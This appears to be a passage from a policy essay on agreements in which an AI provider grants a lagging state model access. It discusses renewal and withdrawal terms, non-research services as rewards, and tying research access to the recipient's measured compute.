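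A recipient that must ask for renewal twice a year has little security, and the provider could demand something new each time. If the recipient's restraint also ends when access does, both sides have something to lose. But the recipient keeps the methods it learned and any model it distilled, so ending both at once favours it. MIRI's draft requires a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets it could use to build superintelligence. An access agreement could include a milder version that keeps the limits on training runs for a year after access ends. The recipient would want something in return, perhaps a promise of a year's notice before the provider declines to renew.

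### Rewards that do not speed up AI research

All these clauses matter less if the reward does little for AI research. Besides the supervised chips in MIRI's draft and the defensive models in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a provider could offer weather forecasting, drug discovery or medical diagnosis as finished services. The recipient's compute could then grow without making the reward more dangerous, so the provider would not need to tie access to compute.

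General-purpose models make this separation difficult. An agent that can maintain a bank's software can also write training code, and the provider would have to check requests to tell the two apart. Some recipients would also value such services less than access to the best general model. Money is easier, in principle, to keep away from research, but it can buy chips. Stafford and Trager point out that a single large payment gives the laggard no reason to stop racing once it has the money. Services that the provider has to keep running avoid that problem.

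An agreement could combine fixed and indexed access. The recipient would get non-research services on fixed terms for several years, so its hospitals and companies could plan around them. Its access to the model for AI research would depend on its measured compute, and the provider could reduce or suspend that access. A recipient that added chips would then risk losing only research access, so it would have less reason to hide them. The threat to suspend research access over a suspected breach would also be easier to believe, because the provider could do it without shutting down a hospital's diagnostic system.
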